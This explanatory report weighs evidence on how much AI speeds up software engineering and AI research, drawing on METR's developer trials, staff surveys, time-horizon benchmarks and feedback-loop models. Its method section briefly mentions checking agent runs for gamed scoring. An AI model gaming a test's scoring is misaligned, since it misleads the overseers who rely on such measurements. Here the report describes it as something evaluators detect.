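# How much current AI speeds up software engineering and AI research: the evidence

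## What would count as AI speeding up AI research

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, writing training code, devising new algorithms and running experiments to test them. AI now does a growing share of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier. Staff there hand whole tasks to agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools, for example to run code.

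If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more with building the next, the result is a feedback loop. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion", as recounted in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a "runaway feedback loop" that ends in extremely fast progress.

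Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, so loops of this kind are not new. Chan and colleagues think AI software could differ in two ways. A company can use an improved model in its research almost immediately, without building a factory, and AI could take over a larger share of the labour with each cycle.

### A one-off gain and a loop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new coding tool makes a company's research 1.5 times as fast, so its models improve 1.5 times as quickly as before. In the first year, three different cases would look the same. The pace could stay at 1.5, which would put the company well ahead of where it would have been, but without a feedback loop. In a feedback loop, the faster research would yield models that speed up research further, and the pace would rise to 2 and then to 3. Between these two cases, each generation of models could add a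 little less speed than the last, and the pace would settle at, say, 1.7.

Which of these happens depends partly on how quickly good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues model this with a quantity r, the "returns to research effort", for a company that has already automated all of its research. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. However, this projection relies on limited data and a simplified model, and no company has yet automated all of its research. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains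 so far fall short of what an explosion would require, though they think newer systems are getting close.

The usual name for this, "recursive self-improvement", is ambiguous. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found people using it to mean any feedback from models to better models, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or AI that improves itself with no humans involved. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a sudden takeoff.

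### The chain from a task to a model

For AI to be speeding up its own development, four things have to hold in turn:

1. A given task takes less time with AI.
2. A person who works with AI produces more of value.
3. The company's research as a whole moves faster.
4. The company's models improve at a faster rate. This is end-to-end acceleration.

The feedback loop is complete only if the better models then speed up research again. Most published figures measure one step in this process, usually an early one, and a gain there can shrink at each later step.

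Even task time can cause confusion, because some studies report time and others report speed. Relative speed is 1 divided by relative time. In METR's first randomised trial (an experiment in which chance decides which tasks people may do with AI), tasks took 19% longer with AI, a result that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The participants were working at 1/1.19 = 0.84 times their normal speed. If tasks take 18% less time, people work at 1/0.82 = 1.22 times normal speed. The difference between the two measures grows with the time saved: half the time is twice the speed, 80% less time is five times the speed, and 90% less is ten times. Mistaking an 80% saving for a 90% one, or the reverse, therefore doubles or halves the estimated speed.

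### Speed and value

Speed uplift is how many times faster a person finishes given tasks with AI than without it. Value uplift is how many times more useful work the person produces. In its survey of technical workers, METR illustrates the difference with researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The speed uplift is large because the dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, but the value uplift is small because the dashboard matters little to the project. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick.

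METR (2026) gives an example in a note from May. An engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, which are proposed code changes that go through review before they join the main code. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the day yields four of each. If AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the day yields four documents and eight pull requests.

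The size of the gain depends on how it is measured. The old day's output used to take eight hours and would now take six, which is 1.33 times faster. The new day's output takes eight hours and would have taken twelve before AI, which is 1.5 times faster. The value uplift is between these two figures and depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. METR's example defines value as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so having many of one is worth little without the other, and the value uplift is 1.41.

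In a second version of the example, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after, and the three answers spread out:

| Measure of the gain | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on the old mix of tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed uplift on the new mix of tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

An engineer in the right-hand column could honestly answer 1.67 or 3, depending on which tasks came to mind. The order of the rows also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and planning their day accordingly. They often don't, and METR warns that mistaken beliefs could reverse the order.

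Studies that measure time well have the same problem. In an analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) cautions that people who finish their AI-assisted tasks ten times faster are probably not creating ten times as much value. Some developers in METR's later trial reported choosing different tasks because they had agents, so METR (2026) concedes that the time differences in that trial may not represent differences in value. Value is a better measure than time, but it is much harder to quantify.

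### Why the whole speeds up less than the part

Research is a sequence of different jobs, and AI does not speed them all up equally. Gene Amdahl made the corresponding point about computers with many processors in 1967, and the formula that carries his name applies to any process with a fast part and a slow part:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

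A hypothetical project takes 100 hours, 30 of them coding. If AI makes coding 4 times faster, coding takes 7.5 hours and the project takes 77.5, which is 1.29 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so the project could be at most 1.43 times faster. If AI instead made 80% of the work 4 times faster, those 80 hours would become 20 and the project would take 40, which is 2.5 times faster overall.

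The formula holds only if the slow part stays the same size, but it may grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company's engineers pushed more code, and that employees with capable models now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If the extra code in the 100-hour project adds ten hours of review, the gain drops from 1.29 to 1.14.

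But p can also grow, because each better model may do work that the last one could not. Raising p from 30% to 80% increases the ceiling from 1.43 to 5. Much of the disagreement about feedback loops is about how far and how soon p will rise.

### Experiments need computing power

Faster coding also does nothing, by itself, to supply the machines on which experiments run. Anthropic makes the distinction in passing: writing the code and running the experiment now cost almost nothing in human time, but they still cost computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats research labour and computing power as two inputs, each of which limits the use a company can make of the other. In the formula Tadepalli borrows, progress in AI software is proportional to

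(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Under a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, four times the labour with the same machines makes software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Better models also come from bigger training runs, which faster researchers do not supply. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model from 2026), Greenblatt guesses that labour 4 times as fast would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

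Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers how much faster researchers are working from how much faster models are improving. If a company's models improve twice as fast because of better software alone, its algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast, and its researchers must be working something like four to nine times as fast. Cotra means this literally, as if each researcher had several days for every day that passed. Hiring several times as many people would achieve less, because people duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other.

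Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. A researcher writing for METR (2026) in July guessed about 3.5 times, and Greenblatt guessed 5. Anthropic's estimate, which Greenblatt quotes and disputes, was around 40, roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. None of these is a measurement. Converting a figure for faster work into one for faster progress requires an estimate like these, and the choice of estimate can affect the result more than the original figure does.

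It is also unclear whether a shortage of computing power would stop a feedback loop or only slow it. Under Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps somewhat. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, in which case the limited data suggest that software advances alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, which is evidence against this possibility, but nobody knows how far the method extends. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

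When models improve faster, the cause may be something other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks models with a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. More computing power can also make models improve faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists this as a limitation of tracking the cost of reaching a given score, because the gains may come entirely from larger training runs.

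### Two readings of AI in the laboratory

CSET's January 2026 report came out of a closed workshop in July 2025 that brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. There was agreement that the companies were using their best models to build better ones, but not about what this amounted to. Some observers saw the early stages of Good's loop and a step towards AI carrying out research from end to end. Others saw an extension of ordinary software tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets or from machine code to modern programming languages.

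Toner and colleagues found that these readings rest on different views of how automation proceeds. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the work, its early bottlenecks give way, and the gains compound. In the second, AI's share grows just as much, but each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next, and capabilities level off. In the third, which follows Amdahl's law, AI never manages to automate some activities, and these limit the overall pace. In the fourth, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central.

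The workshop also found that evidence may not settle the question in advance. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a limit on its general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tooling that engineers will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, the sceptic can reply that these were the easy ones to specify and check.

That is a problem for forecasts, but less of one for estimating what AI has sped up so far. There are three kinds of evidence on this. Trials and surveys of people who work with AI help show how long tasks take and how much value the work produces. Tests of AI working alone indicate how much of the work AI could take over. These include METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. The companies' own figures come closest to measuring the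 pace of research and of model improvement, but outsiders see the least of this evidence. Even METR, with unusual access to Anthropic, had to publish without most of the evidence it found most informative.

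## How much faster people work with AI

Trials of code-completion tools before 2025 mostly found gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023), for example, found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, built a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. But this was a small exercise, and AI models were probably trained on many like it. Other trials used real work but counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which AI can increase without anybody getting more done. METR tried to avoid both problems by timing experienced developers on their own projects, on tasks they had defined before they knew whether they could use AI.

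### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, that were usually two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed.

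On those 136 tasks, the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. They recorded their screens, reported their own working time and earned $150 an hour.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their forecasts implied 76 minutes with it and their estimates after the study implied 80, while the measured effect implies 119. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who were further off than the developers. They predicted 39% and 38% less time, respectively.

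The developers misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took, but they had a fair idea of which tasks were long and which were short. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

The 19% comes from a regression that corrects for how hard each task was:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. The correction matters because the tasks with AI allowed were, by chance, slightly harder. The raw averages give a slowdown of 34%.

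### Why the developers were slower

Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Over-optimism about AI is therefore one of the five explanations for the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found evidence for, out of the 21 they examined. The other four are that the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers build up over years. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and on the tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had often done before. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps in managing code) estimated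 that AI saved three hours.

One participant, who maintains jsdom, a million-line project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, later published an account of their 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed. The agents kept missing the project's conventions, even with examples in neighbouring folders, so the maintainer had to check their work and rewrite the prompts repeatedly. One model kept adding a constant that was not in the web standard. A job that involved writing many tests took 4 hours 20 minutes against an estimate of one hour. Some repetitive tasks were more fun with AI because getting the agent to do everything became like a game, but the maintainer doubted that they went any faster. On the tasks without AI, the maintainer coded without distractions.

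That helps explain how people can lose time while feeling that they are saving it. Becker and colleagues also considered whether developers were knowingly trading speed for ease. Developers gave mixed reports about effort, but 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so they evidently got some benefit from it.

Could the slowdown be a product of the experiment itself? Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations, most of them of this kind:

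- Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor was not the cause.
- In 54 recordings of tasks without AI, only three showed someone breaking the rule.
- Developers who finished every task that they had committed to were 21% slower with AI.
- Times from the screen recordings gave a 25% slowdown, against 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks.

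The researchers could not determine whether ten other factors contributed to the slowdown. For example, some developers thought that taking part in the study had led them to overuse AI. AI may also have led developers to do more than a task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time with AI, although that difference could be due to chance. But the developers who reported doing extra work were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation.

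Much of the argument about the trial concerns the developers' experience with the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the others, and nobody seemed to improve over the first 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the skill might take a long time to learn. But after publication, a second developer told METR they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. This developer was slower with AI, and adding their tasks reduces the 25% gain to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

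The small sample is a more serious limitation. With 16 developers, the confidence interval comes within two percentage points of no effect, and the subgroup analyses are only suggestive. The setting was also unusual, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. They add that some of the developers were probably faster with AI. The jsdom maintainer thought the best hope for a speedup was running many agents in parallel, which the trial was not designed to measure.

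### The follow-up trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents had become common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Negative numbers in the table mean tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
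|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The new estimates show a speedup instead of a slowdown, but both intervals include no effect. The estimate for the new developers is closer to zero than the other group's, even though their projects included smaller and younger ones, where the explanations for the 2025 slowdown would predict bigger gains. With intervals this wide, that difference may be due to chance.

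METR considers the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect had grown, mainly because of selection effects, distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. More developers now refused to do half their tasks without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The people who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay out of the study.

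The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Holding back such tasks can make the measured time saving too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer holds back those four, METR measures 10%.

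METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the rules. This weakens the comparison with 2025 even for the returning developers, since only those willing to work for a third of the earlier pay came back. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

The reported times had become harder to interpret. A developer who works on something unrelated while an agent runs has no obvious way to report how long the task took. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had AI, so the finished work was not always the same.

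The refusals and the missing tasks both hide gains, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. It believes these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more confidently that the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, although the method is now unreliable. METR is fairly sure that recent models speed up work, but much less sure by how much.

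An outside analyst used METR's published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might change the result. Over the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most. The analyst then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, which gave an overall reduction of 20%, or 1.25 times the speed. This estimate is rough, and its assumptions favour a large effect, but it can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as a job that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

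METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot from November, randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models from the same year, but it comes from one task with a clear numerical goal. It also leaves out the speed-up from Opus 4.6 itself, which would have to be multiplied by 1.8 to estimate the gain over working without AI.

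### Estimates from transcripts and merged code

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) does this for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026. A language model used a condensed version of each transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the working parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

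The savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, and the real gain is probably well below that for several reasons. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the language model's estimates against, and the model's were higher in most cases. The staff are also specialists, so they would have been faster than a generic engineer. And some of the work would not have been done without AI. One staff member said this of about half of eight pull requests, and that half made up 47% of the estimated time to do the sample by hand.

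People also use agents for only part of the day. In METR's example, a researcher who codes for four hours at 4 times the normal speed and spends another four in meetings works at only 2.5 times the normal speed overall.

The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR concludes that its 2025 trial, which had developers take tasks one at a time, may have understated how much AI can help people who run several agents at once. METR can't tell whether the extra agents caused the larger saving, or whether the additional work had much value.

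Epoch AI adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how many hours each merged pull request would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI added up the hours for each day that each of 41 core contributors worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these days contained work that, by these estimates, would have taken more than 24 hours. A year earlier the share was 2%, but that was only about two days out of 101. The share was around 1% in the second half of 2025, which is a firmer figure, and nearly all of the rise came in 2026. The size of the gain is less certain than the trend, because the highest of the three estimates for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

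### What technical workers report

Surveys reach far more people than trials do, but they rely on people's own estimates. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3 times. METR asked about value uplift in three ways, including how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median value uplift ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across the three questions.

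The median respondent estimated their value uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is a gain for a period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown, although most respondents worked in settings different from the trial's.

The respondents are not a random sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and the social network X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. About 70% of respondents received payment, $200 on average. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer.

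METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or the trial may have made them too cautious. Their work may also differ from other people's. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a value uplift of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

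The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount these answers. Developers in that trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Working 3 times as fast means taking 67% less time. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same amount, the true saving would be 27%, and they would be working about 1.4 times as fast. But METR measured that gap on 16 people using tools from early 2025, so it could be quite different now. METR knows of no other study that has compared beliefs and measurements for the same people.

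### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions about new models. METR points out that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. The survey for Mythos Preview polled 130 people on Slack. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of over 3, according to a thread by the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk that the forum user wunan reproduced. A gap that large usually indicates that a few people gave very high answers. Wijk suspected that the figures were inflated, but thought Anthropic had published very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

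The reported uplift rose to about 4 times for Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version on February 24 and the company published the card on April 7, so respondents had at most six weeks to compare the model with working without AI. Many of them had presumably not worked without AI for some time.

METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI. That inflates the answer if they have moved towards work that AI does quickly but that matters less. METR recommends asking about value instead, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Even if the estimate of 4 times were right for individual employees, Anthropic's models would not improve 4 times as fast.

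Anthropic has continued to collect this kind of evidence. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team reviewed employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees during its 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. In July, Thomas Kwa made an argument for METR that doesn't rely on self-reported uplift. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa concluded from this figure that coding agents alone give the company's individual researchers an uplift of more than 2 times.

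## What AI can do alone on software and research tasks

The results of trials and surveys of people working with AI depend on which tasks those people choose and how well they judge their own speed. Tests of AI working alone avoid both problems because every model gets the same tasks and no human help. The best-known measure from such tests is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

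METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary one.
2. METR runs an agent on each task six times and checks for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.
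3. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chance of success is 50%.

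An invented agent with h = 10 hours and β = 0.6 would succeed on about 65% of attempts at five-hour tasks, 50% at ten hours and 35% at twenty. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, the number of times ten hours must be halved to reach the agent's 80% horizon, which is about 2 hours. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

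The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for how long an agent can run unattended. The wording of Anthropic's own essay makes that mistake easy, since it reports that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. A task's length also has to come from a single connected job. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

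Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the second by 6.9.

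Those two rates cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that METR revised its estimate. On the original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was already down to 165 days. The rest of the drop came mostly from the change in tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models such as GPT-4 and raised them for newer ones such as GPT-5. For the period since 2019, the doubling time is still about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

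In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The table uses figures reported after that date.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
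| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The estimates become much less certain towards the bottom of the table. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 tasks, since only 5 of the 228 are that long. When a model passes nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others.

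METR has since built longer tests. In April 2026, it reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, such as reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizon in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from this update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply the horizon by ten in a year.

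In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with allowance for errors in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in the timings, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the growth rate because it would affect all the tasks equally. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

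Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. But in data from 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that flat stretch between early 2024 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth measured since 2023. The flat stretch can't explain the growth from 2 hours to 12 and beyond.

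### Why a long horizon is not an equal speed-up

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent has a two-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. An engineer spends 15 minutes writing instructions and 30 minutes checking the result, then does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The average time is 0.75 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.75 hours, so the agent makes the engineer only 1.14 times as fast. Better reliability or quicker checking would make the speedup much larger, but the horizon alone doesn't determine either of them.

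The human timings also make the agents look more capable, because METR's testers are skilled but new to the code. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the project would often finish a "two-hour" task sooner. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's 2025 trial had worked on their projects for five years on average.

Another weakness of these tests is their scoring. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that they did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole. SWE-bench, a standard coding test, has the same weakness. It gives a model a real bug report and counts the fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports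 that when METR had maintainers review fixes that passed, the maintainers rejected about half for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions. A rejected fix may still be useful, since a maintainer might accept it after corrections, but those take someone's time.

METR has responded to part of this objection by pointing to similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. If the horizon on real work is shorter than on benchmarks but doubles just as fast, the objection implies only a fixed delay. A horizon 33 times shorter that doubles every 4.3 months is about 22 months behind.

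Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar number by comparing METR-style estimates with data from inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. If so, 22 months is too optimistic.

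However, the record covers only four months at one company, and Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capability index instead of measuring them. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon especially, since a model that fails more than 20% of even the shortest tasks has no 80% horizon.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They also handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports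 can both be true, because an agent that completes some three-day tasks may still fail at half of the three-hour ones.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its benchmark-based capability index.

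### Tests of research work

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while the code still passes correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

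The 52-fold speedup is in the running time of one program, not in anyone's research as a whole. Anthropic sets the goal in advance and the model can time every attempt, so it can keep trying changes until one works. Code that engineers have already tuned for a large training run probably has far less room for improvement. The human figure also covers one working day at most, so it doesn't show how much a person could achieve in a week. Still, the test fairly represents one common kind of research work, and the model is now well ahead of people at that kind of work.

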